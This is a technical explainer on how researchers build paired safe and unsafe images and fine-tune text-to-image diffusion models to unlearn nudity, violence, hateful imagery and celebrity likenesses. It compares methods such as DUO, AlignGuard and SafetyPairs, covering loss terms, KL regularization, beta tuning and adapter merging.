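### Editing the unsafe image with SDEdit

The simplest way to get a safe version of an image is to replace the unsafe word in its prompt and generate again. Park and colleagues found that this often changed unrelated attributes, so for DUO they used SDEdit, a 2021 editing method that starts from the unsafe image instead of pure noise.

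SDEdit depends on the order in which noise destroys an image. A little noise hides fine detail such as skin texture, while it takes a lot to hide the layout. An image with noise added partway therefore keeps a rough outline of the scene, and denoising it under a new prompt fills in new details around that outline. DUO's recipe for nudity has four steps:

1. Generate an unsafe image from a one-word prompt for nudity.
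2. Add noise up to 0.75 of the full schedule.
3. Denoise the result with "dressed" as the prompt and the unsafe word as a negative prompt.
4. Run the NudeNet detector on both images, and regenerate if the unsafe image contains no nudity or the safe image contains some.

The negative prompt works through classifier-free guidance. In the usual implementation, the unsafe word $c^-$ takes the place of the empty prompt:

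$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^-,t) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^+,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^-,t)]$$

Here $c^+$ is the safe prompt and the scale $s$ is 7.5. Each step moves the picture towards "dressed" and away from nudity.

A noise level of 0.75 makes this a strong edit. Under Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, the original image has a weight of about 0.24 in the mixture, and the noise has a weight of 0.97. The edit can keep the pose and framing, but it may well give the person a different face or the room different furniture. Park and colleagues' claim that the two images differ only in the unsafe concept is too strong, since they themselves say that SDEdit preserves "similar coarse features".

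Patel and colleagues build their pairs for few-step generators in the same way, with a noise level of 0.6, which gives the original image a weight of about 0.40. They also tried other levels, which made little difference to LPIPS or to the number of nudity detections on I2P prompts, so a developer doesn't need to tune this setting carefully to remove nudity. The test is less informative about side effects, because an average LPIPS score would not show whether the model also generates certain faces or hairstyles more often.

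The method takes little compute. Each pair requires one full generation plus the edit, or 80 denoising steps if a full generation takes 50 and the noise level is 0.6. Both images come from the model that will be fine-tuned, so they look like its usual output. If the safe images came from another source, the model could learn to prefer that source's style.

The NudeNet check keeps failed edits out of the training set, but it also limits DUO's working definition of nudity to what NudeNet can recognise. Nudity that NudeNet misses, perhaps in a drawing or a painting, could go undetected both when the pairs are chosen and in the final test, which uses the same detector.

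Violence was harder to pair. Park and colleagues split it into four concepts (blood, suffering, guns and horror) and made 64 pairs for each. The unsafe prompts describe a man bleeding, suffering or holding a gun, and the safe ones describe him in comfort, enjoying himself or at peace. For horror, the safe prompt is "comfort". These prompts are much less exact opposites than the "dressed" prompt is for nudity. A comforting picture differs from a horror picture in its light, colours and subject, so a model trained on such pairs could learn to prefer the comforting picture's version of all three. The recipe also has no detector check for violence. Training was less stable than for nudity, and Park and colleagues do not settle how much the pairs contributed to this.

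### Rewriting the prompt

Liu and colleagues used a language model to write the safe and unsafe prompts for AlignGuard, which covers too many harmful concepts for them to choose a safe word for each by hand. They started from 723 concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. For each concept, the model, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, wrote prompts of up to 15 words describing an unsafe scene, then rewrote each prompt to make it safe. The image generator they wanted to align produced an image from each prompt. The resulting dataset, CoProV2, has 23,690 pairs of prompts, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing.

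CoProV2 replaces an earlier dataset, CoPro, that used the same concepts. Classifiers flagged only 23% of the images from CoPro's unsafe prompts, because many of the prompts produced harmless ones. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that the language model would choose the offensive meaning of an ambiguous word, and the flagged share rose to 43%.

That still leaves more than half of the images from unsafe prompts unflagged. The classifiers presumably missed some harmful images, particularly where the harm depends on context, but other unflagged images are probably harmless. When the "unsafe" image in a pair is harmless, training pushes the model away from whatever else distinguishes that image from its safe partner. DUO regenerates such pairs, but Liu and colleagues don't describe doing so.

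### Does rewriting change too much?

Park and colleagues object that new prompts change unrelated features, while Liu and colleagues call the differences between their prompts minimal. Neither group measured how similar the images in each pair are, although they could easily have done so with LPIPS.

The instruction Liu and colleagues gave the language model does not support their description. They asked for a "very positive statement" and allowed it to be the opposite of the original sentence. They never asked the model to keep the same people, place or composition. The instruction would allow a caption about a street fight to become one about friends celebrating in a sunny park, which would change the setting, light and mood along with the violence. Only the wording connects the two pictures. Liu and colleagues do not mention starting both from the same noise, which would help keep the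 layouts alike.

AlignGuard's other evidence is that its images often keep the layout of the original model's, such as a man's pose in one example. The paper credits the paired training for this. But small changes to a model's weights tend to preserve layout when the starting noise is the same, so these examples are weak evidence that the pairs are responsible.

The evidence against rewriting prompts is also limited. Park and colleagues give an illustrated example and say that unrelated changes happened often. Their prompt for nudity is a single word, so rewriting it replaces the whole description. A 15-word caption can keep a man, a kitchen and a table in both versions, so rewriting it may cause fewer unrelated changes than their example suggests.

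AlignGuard's FID on everyday captions was 70.96, compared with 69.77 for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, so its pairs did little harm to overall image quality. But comparing the finished models doesn't show which kind of pair works better, because AlignGuard and DUO also differ in their losses, adapters and target concepts. Patel and colleagues compared the two losses directly, training both on the same SDEdit pairs. An experiment that trains with one loss on both kinds of pair is still missing.

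The form of the loss suggests that the kind of mismatch matters as much as the amount. If the safe image has a redder sofa in one pair and a bluer one in the next, these differences push the model in opposite directions and largely cancel over many pairs. But if the safe image is nearly always more cheerful, the pushes add up and the model shifts toward generating cheerful pictures. Most of the accidental changes in SDEdit's nudity pairs are probably random, whereas CoProV2's instruction to produce positive scenes introduces a consistent difference. SDEdit therefore seems safer for removing one visual feature and nothing else, while rewriting is more practical for hundreds of concepts.

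### How many pairs are enough

Park and colleagues trained DUO with 1 to 1,024 nudity pairs and tested it against Ring-A-Bell, an automated attack that searches for prompts. The defence improved as the number of pairs increased to 64 and hardly changed after that. Patel and colleagues also used 64 pairs to remove one celebrity's likeness.

DUO's plateau may come partly from using the same one-word prompt for every unsafe nudity image. Beyond some point, more pairs may only add variations on scenes already in the training data. With more varied prompts, additional pairs could keep helping for longer.

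Liu and colleagues conclude that AlignGuard benefits most from large datasets, but their results are erratic. The inappropriate probability was 0.10 with 10% of CoProV2, rose to 0.16 with 25% and 0.17 with 50%, then fell to 0.07 with the full dataset. The CLIP score was about 27 for all three subsets and 32 for the full dataset. If the amount of data were the cause, the scores should have improved gradually, so the jump between half and all of the data suggests that something else differed between the runs. The good result at 10% is still informative because that subset has only about 1,570 training pairs, or roughly 220 per category if they are evenly spread, which is close to the 256 pairs that DUO uses for nudity.

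### What the preferred image should show

Language models usually learn to refuse an unsafe request. The visual equivalent would be a blank picture or a warning, which would be much easier to produce than a matched safe image. Liu and colleagues tested one version of AlignGuard in which the preferred image was always a black frame, and another in which it was the unsafe image with a warning sign on top.

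| Preferred image | Inappropriate probability (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Black frame | 0.21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Warning sign over the unsafe image | 0.16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Paired safe image | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The paired image was clearly the best at preventing unsafe output. The black frame was the worst on every measure. This fits the argument for matched pairs, because a black frame has no content in common with the unsafe image that could cancel out.

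The black frame may have done poorly at removal because it is too easy to learn. Once a model has learned to detect noisy black frames, it can calculate their noise almost exactly, and its error on them falls close to zero. The gap between its errors on the black and unsafe images can then become large, and the gradient small, before training has made the unsafe image much less likely. Liu and colleagues did not report the two errors separately, so this explanation is untested.

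The warning sign did slightly better than the paired image on both FID and CLIP score. The two images in a warning-sign pair are identical outside the sign, a closer match than SDEdit or rewriting can achieve. This may explain why the sign disturbed the rest of the model so little, although the differences are small and the results have no error bars. It would also explain the weaker removal, because any unsafe content the sign doesn't cover also appears in the preferred image. The best preferred image would presumably match the unsafe one just as closely, but without the harmful content.

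Park and colleagues describe SafeGen, another method from 2024, as pairing each unsafe image with a blurred copy and training the model by ordinary supervised learning to produce that copy. Blurring keeps the layout and main colours but removes detail from the whole picture, including the furniture and background. Park and colleagues argue that SDEdit pairs are more selective and that training on blurred images could harm the model's ability to draw. This is plausible, but they did not include SafeGen in their experiments. SafeGen also has a different aim, since it teaches the model a fixed response to unsafe scenes, while DUO and AlignGuard try to make the model draw a sensible safe picture.

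### Editing by instruction and checking the result

Newer editing models can follow written instructions such as "replace the cigarette with a pencil", which allows a much smaller change than redrawing the scene. In *SAFETYPAIRS*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used such models in an automated pipeline that makes pairs of safe and unsafe images. They designed it for guard models, the classifiers that judge whether an image is safe, which misjudge these pairs more often than ordinary images.

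The pipeline starts from real unsafe images in an existing dataset, each with a written safety policy and an explanation of how the image breaks it. It only turns unsafe images into safe ones, which Helbling and colleagues found gave more realistic results than the reverse. They reason that an unsafe image usually has one thing wrong with it, whereas a safe image can become unsafe in many ways.

A vision-language model first receives the unsafe image and the policy and writes a caption of the image. GPT-4o then uses the caption, the policy and the explanation to write an editing instruction of fewer than 15 words. Under GPT-4o's guidelines, the instruction should make the smallest change that satisfies the policy, without changing the perspective or composition. The editing model FLUX.1 Kontext applies the instruction four times with different random seeds.

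Because editing models often make mistakes, a language model also writes about five yes-or-no questions for each edit, covering what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. GPT-4o answers them by looking at the edited image, and the pipeline rejects the edit if any answer is wrong. In one example, this check detected a flag that the editing model had needlessly altered. The questions are only about concrete objects, not about whether the image is safe, which vision-language models often misjudge. If all four edits fail, the pipeline writes a new instruction, up to three times in total.

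The questions filtered out 72% of the edits. Helbling and colleagues then checked the remaining images themselves and rejected 23% of those, leaving about 22 of every 100 edits. Without the human check, nearly a quarter of the pairs would have been faulty. The final set has 1,510 pairs in nine categories and took about three days to generate on four A100 GPUs.

An edited image may follow its instruction and still not be safe enough for unlearning. In one of the example instructions that Helbling and colleagues give GPT-4o, a masked attacker corners a frightened man with a knife, and the suggested edit replaces the knife with a baseball bat, which leaves the man under threat. The accompanying questions check only whether the attacker holds a knife or a bat, so the edited image would pass. Training on this pair would teach a generator to prefer one violent scene to another. The example also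 has no question about what should stay the same, although the pipeline relies on such questions to catch needless changes.

Patel and colleagues mention SafetyPairs as complementary work but used SDEdit for their own training. Training a generator on the existing SafetyPairs images would bring another difficulty, because the unsafe images are real while the safe ones have all passed through FLUX.1 Kontext. Any consistent trace left by the editor would separate the two groups as reliably as the harmful content does. A developer could reduce this problem by starting from the generator's own unsafe images and running the safe ones through the same editor with a harmless instruction. Checking that the rest of the scene is preserved would also improve the other recipes, since DUO checks only for nudity and AlignGuard doesn't check the finished images at all.

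### Choosing from several images of the same prompt

In *A Benchmark for Text-to-Image Alignment and Kernelized Direct Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Borah and colleagues (2025) built DETONATE, a dataset of about 100,000 pairs for hateful imagery, without editing images. They collected hateful posts about race, gender and disability and used them as prompts for Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Midjourney. They generated ten images for each prompt, and vision-language models and two human annotators labelled each image as hateful or not. For each prompt, they paired a non-hateful image, as the preferred one, with a hateful image, as the dispreferred one.

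The labels count only hate that is visible in the image, not hate that depends on reading the prompt. Human and machine labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). The size of the dataset is less clear, because Prasad and colleagues give about 25,000 prompts and describe one pair per prompt, which would make about 25,000 pairs, not 100,000.

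This method has two advantages over the others. Both images are genuine responses to the same prompt, as the derivation of the DPO loss requires, and neither has the artefacts of an editing tool. But the two images can differ in anything the prompt leaves open, such as the number of people, the setting and the style. Many of these differences should be random and cancel out over thousands of pairs, but others may correlate with the safe or unsafe label. For example, if most of the non-hateful images for prompts about disability show no disabled person, the model would learn to leave disabled people out. The method also fails for any prompt that always produces an unsafe image, and those may be the prompts for which a safe counterpart matters most.

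Training on these pairs with Diffusion-DPO reduced hateful output. Prasad and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL's toxicity score fell from 0.31 to 0.19, while its CLIP score stayed at 0.325. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were similar, with toxicity falling from 0.28 to 0.17. So pairs don't need matching layouts to make a model safer. However, these tests used prompts from the same dataset, and they do not show whether the training also changed how the models draw the targeted groups in harmless pictures.

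Prasad and colleagues got lower toxicity with their own loss, which passes the usual preference score through a nonlinear function and adds a term for how well each image matches the prompt. The best version reduced toxicity on Stable Diffusion XL to 0.12 and raised the CLIP score to 0.450. The higher CLIP score is odd, because a less hateful image should normally match a hateful prompt less well. The added term may partly explain it, since it rewards a match between the prompt and the preferred image.

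### Targets with no natural counterpart

All these methods need a safe version of the scene. For a celebrity, Patel and colleagues replace the name with "a man" or "a woman" and edit the image to match. Objects are harder to replace. A golf ball could become a tennis ball, an egg or an empty patch of grass, and the model would learn to draw whichever one the developer chose when someone asked for a golf ball.

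Patel and colleagues avoid the choice for objects by using no preferred image, as in NPO. A separate retention term keeps the model close to the original on images of other objects. These images don't need to be edited or paired, so the team generates them by prompting for a picture of each object.

They tested this on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes that includes churches, parachutes and golf balls. For each class in turn, they removed it from a few-step version of the DreamShaper model and used a classifier to measure how often the model still drew it and how often it drew the other nine correctly. They combined the two results in a harmonic mean:

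$$H = \frac{2\,(1-A_{\text{target}})\,A_{\text{other}}}{(1-A_{\text{target}})+A_{\text{other}}}$$

$A_{\text{target}}$ is the classifier's accuracy on the removed class, and $A_{\text{other}}$ is its accuracy on the other classes. A method can score well only if it removes the target class and preserves the others, because the harmonic mean is low if either part is low.

| Method | Accuracy on removed class | Accuracy on other classes | Harmonic mean | LPIPS |
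|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 64.08% | 62.19% | 45.54 | 0 |
| ESD-u | 1.38% | 36.76% | 53.55 | 0.33 |
| FADE | 0.08% | 59.29% | 74.42 | 0.12 |
| CePU | 0% | 60.85% | 75.66 | 0.09 |

CePU scores only slightly higher than FADE, a 2025 eraser with a term to protect neighbouring concepts. Neither method had much room to do better, because the unedited model drew the other classes recognisably only 62.19% of the time. An eraser that removed the target completely and changed nothing else would score about 76.7.

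The averages also include some easy removals. The classifier recognised only 7.6% of the unedited model's cassette players and fewer than 20% of its churches and chainsaws, which left little to remove. Golf balls and French horns are a better test because the classifier had recognised nearly all of them. CePU removed both completely. Removing French horns with CePU lowered accuracy on the other classes from 64.00% to 61.33%, while FADE lowered it to 55.11%.

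Without a safe image, the retention term must also preserve the grass beneath a golf ball, and it can do so only if the images of other objects include similar scenes. Patel and colleagues choose those images from the classes they want to keep. If they test the same nine classes, the results show that CePU can preserve objects it trains on, but not how well it preserves the many objects in neither set.

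## Choosing the training prompts and protecting the rest of the model

A training example includes prompts as well as a pair of images, because the generator predicts noise from a noisy image and a prompt together. The developer has to choose which prompt accompanies each image, and that choice helps determine whether the model loses the ability to draw nudity or only learns to draw something else when a prompt asks for nudity in certain words.

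### Which prompt accompanies the pair

The DPO derivation requires both images in a pair to have the same prompt, and Patel and colleagues use the unsafe prompt. The model therefore learns to generate a clothed figure when prompted for nudity. If each image had its own prompt, the model would not learn what to generate for an unsafe one.

For nudity, Patel and colleagues took 800 unsafe prompts from earlier work, each paired with a safe version that only removes the words for nudity. Training on 800 different scenes gives the model less opportunity to tie the change to a single phrase. DUO's unsafe nudity images, by contrast, are all generated from one word. Park and colleagues write DUO's loss without a prompt, so the published equations do not show whether the model receives that word, an empty prompt or something else during training.

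A model trained with an unsafe prompt may learn only to add clothes when the unsafe words appear, rather than to stop drawing nudity altogether. Both changes lower the loss, but the first would leave the model with the same weakness as prompt-based erasers, even though it was trained on images. DUO reduces this risk by leaving the cross-attention layers untrained. Patel and colleagues do the same in every preference method they test, to avoid "overfitting to specific text prompts".

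This safeguard is only partial because the frozen cross-attention layers still add each word's value vector to the image's internal features, and the trained layers after them can learn to respond to that added information. A developer could check for this by measuring the noise-prediction error on unsafe images under an empty prompt, before and after training. If the error rises as much under the empty prompt as under the unsafe prompt, the change does not depend on the prompt's wording.

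Classifier-free guidance complicates the picture, because it amplifies changes that depend on the prompt. Let $d_c$ be the change that training makes to the prediction with the prompt, and $d_0$ the change to the prediction without it. The guided prediction then changes by

$$s\,d_c + (1-s)\,d_0$$

With a guidance scale $s$ of 7.5, a change that affects only the prediction made with the prompt is 7.5 times as large in the guided prediction. If training changes the predictions with and without the prompt equally, the change keeps its original size. Guidance therefore doesn't amplify the removal of a visual feature under every prompt, and training must alter the network more to produce the same visible effect. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment, but it means that a rapid fall in unsafe images is weak evidence that the model has lost the feature.

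### AlignGuard's second comparison

Liu and colleagues had a different concern about the unsafe prompt. It trains the model to produce an image that doesn't match the request, and a model that learns this too broadly will also disregard harmless requests. AlignGuard therefore compares the same two images twice:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^+, x^-, c^-) + L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^+, x^-, c^+)$$

The safe image $x^+$ is the preferred image in both terms. In the first term, the model receives the unsafe prompt $c^-$, and in the second, $c^+$, the rewritten prompt that produced the safe image. If $c^-$ describes a street fight and $c^+$ describes friends celebrating, the model learns to prefer the picture of the celebration under either prompt.

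Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the second term:

| Version | Inappropriate probability (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| First term only | 0.16 | 74.82 | 30.78 |
| Both terms | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The second term improved all three scores. Relative to the unedited model, FID rose by 1.19 with the term and 5.05 without it, and the CLIP score fell by 1.20 with the term and 2.74 without it. The paper's discussion reverses these two results, stating that FID is lower and the CLIP score higher without the term.

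The gain in safety is more surprising, because a term that protects ordinary images would normally reduce safety somewhat. This may be because the safe image is preferred under both prompts. A change to the model that applies whatever the prompt lowers both terms, while a change tied to unsafe words lowers only the first. The second term may therefore push training towards visual features, much as DUO's frozen cross-attention layers are meant to. The full version also makes twice as many comparisons per update, so some of the gain in safety may come from more training, although that would not explain why ordinary images degraded less. Training with the first term alone for twice as many steps would help separate the two explanations.

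Despite its purpose, the second term does not hold the model to its original output. Like any DPO loss, it depends only on the gap between two errors, so it can fall when the model becomes even less likely to produce the unsafe image from a prompt that would rarely have produced it. It also applies only to the rewritten prompts in CoProV2, all of which began as descriptions of harmful scenes. CePU instead adds a retention term that ties the model's prediction for the safe image and prompt directly to the original model's.

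AlignGuard preserved image quality less well on SDXL, a larger model, where FID rose from 68.90 to 75.20. However, the outputs still varied after training, rather than collapsing to the same few safe images. Across 2,100 pairs of outputs, the average LPIPS between two images stayed at 0.71 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fell only from 0.62 to 0.59 for SDXL.

### Why the KL penalty leaves other images exposed

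The DPO derivation includes a KL penalty for departing from the reference model, but Park and colleagues found that this penalty alone doesn't sufficiently protect the rest of the model. Theoretical work on language models helps explain why.

The KL divergence is an average over everything the trained model generates, but DPO evaluates only fixed pairs during training, so the penalty does not directly constrain any other image. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that the KL divergence between a model trained this way and its reference can be infinite if the training data do not cover everything the model could produce. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it samples from the model during training and can penalise the divergence directly.

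A toy model that can draw only three images shows the problem. One image is safe, one is unsafe, and the third, perhaps a corrupted picture, never appears in the training pairs. With $\beta = 1$:

| Model | Safe image | Unsafe image | Third image | DPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.693 | 0 |
| A | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.978 | 0.095 | 4.41 |

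Model A does what the developer wants, while model B has almost stopped generating either training image. Their losses are equal because both models make the safe image ten times as likely as the unsafe one, although A would score much better on the objective from which DPO is derived.

In unlearning, the safe image always wins, but the problem can occur without this. Song and colleagues assume bounded rewards, which means that either answer can win, and DPO still fails when the data cover too little. An unlearning set of nude and dressed figures covers very little of what an image generator can draw.

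Even a properly enforced KL penalty would protect harmless content poorly. The divergence is averaged over the images the trained model generates, so content it no longer generates is left out. If a subject made up 1% of the original model's images and the trained model never generates it, the divergence can be as low as $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01. Such a small divergence is useful when removing nudity, but it can be just as small when the model loses any other equally common subject.

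*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak for language models as well, and proposes the chi-squared divergence instead. This measure averages the ratios between the two models' probabilities rather than their logarithms, so it grows much faster. In the toy example, it is 0.66 for model A and about 95 for model B. The paper also concludes that adding ordinary supervised training to DPO does not prevent the model from degrading as it drifts. For image generators, this is a reason not to rely on extra training on the safe image in each pair, since those images cover the same narrow range. Diffusion-SDPO, the safeguard from Fu and colleagues, has a similar limit because it protects only the preferred image in each pair.

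Song and colleagues propose a hybrid that keeps the DPO loss for the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the model. On a text-summarisation task, it beat DPO in GPT-4 evaluations and stayed closer to the reference model. An image version would generate pictures from harmless prompts throughout training and compare the trained and reference models on them. This would take a lot of computation for a diffusion model that needs 50 steps per picture, and DUO uses a substitute that takes much less.

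### Holding the output on pure noise fixed

DUO's output-preserving term requires the trained model to make the same prediction as the original when the input is pure noise:

$$L_{\text{preserve}} = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_T, T) - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_T, T)\rVert^2, \qquad x_T \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Each update draws new noise, passes it through both models at the highest timestep and penalises the difference between their predictions. This penalty needs no images or sampling, only one more pass through each network. *Putting a stop to dangerous imagination* (2025), a post about DUO from NAVER Cloud, one of the companies behind the method, explains that pure noise carries no information about which image is preferred. The penalty can therefore hold the output fixed at that timestep without directly opposing the preference loss, which acts on noisy versions of real pairs. Part of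 the image is still visible in those versions, and the model remains free to change how it completes the rest.

The first denoising step is a good place to protect because small differences there have large effects. A diffusion model's noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished picture. It follows from a lemma that Patel and colleagues prove that a squared difference between two models' noise predictions becomes a squared difference in their estimated pictures multiplied by

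$$\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

Under Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, this factor is more than 200 at the last timestep, where sampling begins, but only about 16 at three-quarters of the schedule. A slight drift at the start would therefore considerably change the model's first estimate of the picture, which every later step builds on. Holding the first step fixed should preserve the layout and main colours, while the later steps can still replace bare skin with clothing.

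For the same reason, the protection is incomplete. Faces, textures and small objects take shape at lower noise levels, where the term has no direct effect. At those levels, preserving harmless content depends on the cancellation between matched images and on whatever restraint $\beta$ provides. The term may also preserve some of what the developer wants to remove, because the original model's first estimate for an unsafe prompt may already include the pose and large areas of skin colour.

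Park and colleagues trained DUO with and without its output-preserving term and concluded that the preference loss alone did not protect unrelated images well enough. Patel and colleagues trained plain Diffusion-DPO, DUO and AlignGuard (under its first name, SafetyDPO) on the same pairs. All three methods used rank-32 adapters outside the cross-attention layers, so the remaining differences should come mainly from DUO's output-preserving term and AlignGuard's second comparison. They trained three few-step models, two versions of DreamShaper (V7 and V8) and SD-Turbo. Their identity test removes the actress Angelina Jolie and then checks whether a classifier still recognises her and four other celebrities.

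| Test | Diffusion-DPO | DUO | AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, V8: target still recognised | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Identity, V8: others recognised (67.97% before) | 8.59% | 26.17% | 32.81% |
| Identity, V8: LPIPS | 0.100 | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| Identity, V7: target still recognised | 25.00% | 28.12% | 34.38% |
| Identity, V7: others recognised (69.14% before) | 45.71% | 42.19% | 54.30% |
| Identity, V7: LPIPS | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
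| Nudity, V8: fall in detections | 91.67% | 90.35% | 93.04% |
| Nudity, V8: LPIPS | 0.077 | 0.054 | 0.101 |
| Nudity, SD-Turbo: fall in detections | 93.15% | 88.81% | 98.17% |
| Nudity, SD-Turbo: LPIPS | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.137 |

The identity test on V8 provides the clearest evidence for DUO's term. All three methods removed the target completely, but DUO changed harmless images only about a third as much as plain Diffusion-DPO and left other celebrities recognisable three times as often. In both nudity tests, however, DUO kept harmless images closer to the original but blocked less nudity. A higher $\beta$ might achieve the same trade-off without the extra term. On V7, DUO did worse than plain Diffusion-DPO at both removing the target and preserving the other celebrities.

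AlignGuard's second comparison preserved other celebrities better than DUO's term on both versions of DreamShaper. This makes sense because its safe prompts ask for portraits of an unnamed woman, which are much closer to portraits of other actresses than the pure noise used in DUO's term. But on the nudity test with V8, AlignGuard changed harmless images more than the other two methods did. Tests on few-step models may also understate how well DUO and AlignGuard can work, since Patel and colleagues argue that losses based on noise-prediction errors suit such models poorly.

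### Setting β

Neither of these terms removes the trade-off between blocking unsafe images and leaving the rest alone, so the developer still has to choose a value of $\beta$. Developers usually train several models with different values and plot each model's defence success rate against its 1 − LPIPS for harmless prompts. Park and colleagues did this for values from 100 to 2,000. Lowering $\beta$ blocks more unsafe images but also changes more of the harmless ones. NAVER Cloud states in its post that the finished model cannot produce harmful content however a user phrases the prompt, but in its own graphs the success rate depends on the strength of the fine-tuning.

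Patel and colleagues drew similar curves and, like Park and colleagues, lowered the learning rate as they raised $\beta$, so their curves also mix the effects of the two settings. They used a rate of 0.0001 at a $\beta$ of 100 and 0.000005 at a $\beta$ of 2,000. Over their 500 updates with AdamW, a variant of Adam, a weight in the adapter could move by about 0.05 at the lower $\beta$ but by only 0.0025 at the higher.

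This hardly matters to a developer who only wants a good model, because any point on the curve is a real model with a measured trade-off. It matters to anyone who copies a published value of $\beta$ without the learning rate, number of steps and optimiser used with it. *PrefPI*, for example, uses a $\beta$ of 1 for robot control with mean squared errors. At that value, the sigmoid stays almost flat unless the errors are much larger than is typical for images, so the push against the dispreferred example barely fades. This may be one reason the method needs a cap on the term for that example.

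The best $\beta$ also depends on the concept. After nudity removal with DUO, FID on 30,000 COCO captions was between 13.59 and 13.65, compared with 13.52 for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. After violence removal, it was 13.37 at a $\beta$ of 1,000 but 18.28 at 500. The difference between 13.37 and 13.52 is too small to count as an improvement, but a $\beta$ of 500, which Park and colleagues recommend for nudity, clearly reduced quality. This may be because the image pairs for violence match less closely, and a lower $\beta$ allows training to push the model further from content that differs within a pair.

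FID can also stay nearly unchanged despite side effects, because everyday captions include few of the scenes that nudity removal is most likely to affect, such as beaches or classical sculpture. Measuring LPIPS on harmless prompts close to the removed concept would be a stricter test.

A developer can reasonably start with a setting that certainly removes the concept and then weaken it. Patel and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of 100 with a learning rate of 0.0001 worked reliably as a starting point for all their preference methods. The developer can then raise $\beta$ gradually, measure both sides of the trade-off at each step, and keep the highest value that still blocks enough unsafe images. The threshold should reflect the expected attacker, since Park and colleagues recommend a lower $\beta$ for models whose weights are public. Each new concept needs its own sweep, and trying a second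 learning rate at the chosen $\beta$ would show which of the two settings is responsible for the result.

The size of the adapter also affects the trade-off. Liu and colleagues do not give a $\beta$ for AlignGuard, but they tested four adapter ranks:

| Measure | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate probability | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| FID | 68.68 | 70.96 | 73.42 | 77.67 |
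| CLIP score | 32.87 | 32.32 | 31.91 | 30.99 |

They chose rank 4 as a compromise, although rank 2 was almost as safe and harmed ordinary images less. Raising the rank from 8 to 16 did not improve safety further and raised FID by more than 4 points. The extra capacity changed the model in ways that did not affect the safety score. A developer who has found a suitable $\beta$ should therefore also check whether a smaller adapter gives the same protection.

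## Removing many kinds of unsafe content at once

Nudity is a fairly uniform target because a nude and a dressed figure differ in one visible feature, while violence can involve blood, weapons or a frightened face. Park and colleagues found violence difficult to unlearn with a single LoRA adapter, so they trained one on each of their four sets of violence pairs (blood, suffering, guns and horror) and combined the adapters, though they do not specify how.

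*Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of difficulty. Inside the model, images of one unsafe concept can form several separate clusters, each needing a different correction. A fixed adapter may average these corrections or cover only some of the clusters. Splitting the concept helps, but someone has to choose the parts, which is practical for four concepts but much less so for AlignGuard's 723.

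### One adapter per category

Liu and colleagues noticed that performance declined as they added concepts to AlignGuard's training. They suspect this is because whether something is unsafe depends on context. A knife is harmless in a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment, and an adapter trained on every concept has to learn many such distinctions at once. They therefore trained a separate adapter for each of CoProV2's seven categories. At two hours per adapter, this takes about 14 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5, whereas training one adapter per concept at the same rate would take more than 1,400.

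A user's prompt does not come with a category label, so the model needs all seven protections at once. Adapters loaded together can interfere with each other, and running them separately multiplies the computation needed for each image. Liu and colleagues instead merge them into one adapter before release. MACE, a concept-erasure method from 2024, also merges adapters, but Liu and colleagues point out that it relies on masks showing where a concept appears in the picture. A mask can't mark harassment the way it marks a gun, because harassment has no outline.

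### How Co-Merge chooses neurons

The merging method, Co-Merge, assumes that different kinds of content depend on different neurons, with some responsible for blood and others for bare skin. Each adapter would then make its most important changes in different places, and a merged adapter could take each neuron from whichever adapter uses it most. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 100 unsafe training prompts, spread evenly over the categories.
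2. Run every prompt through the model with each adapter loaded in turn, and record the absolute size of each adapter neuron's output.
3. For each prompt and each neuron, give one vote to the adapter with the largest output.
4. Build the merged adapter by copying each neuron's weights from the adapter with the most votes for it.

Suppose there are three adapters, for violence, nudity and hate, and only four prompts. One neuron might produce these outputs:

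| Prompt describes | Violence adapter | Nudity adapter | Hate adapter | Vote goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A street fight | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Violence |
| A wound | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Violence |
| A nude figure | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.3 | Nudity |
| A hateful banner | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Violence |

The violence adapter wins by three votes to one, so the merged adapter copies its weights for this neuron. If the nudity adapter gets the most votes for the second neuron and the hate adapter for the third, the merged adapter has one neuron from each of these three adapters.

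Each vote counts equally, however large the win. In the table, the nudity adapter has the larger average output (0.78 against 0.55) because it responds strongly to the nude figure, and the merged adapter loses that response. The 100 prompts cover seven categories, with about 14 prompts each, so a neuron that is very important to one category can easily be assigned to another category's adapter. Co-Merge also compares raw outputs, which favors adapters with larger weights overall.

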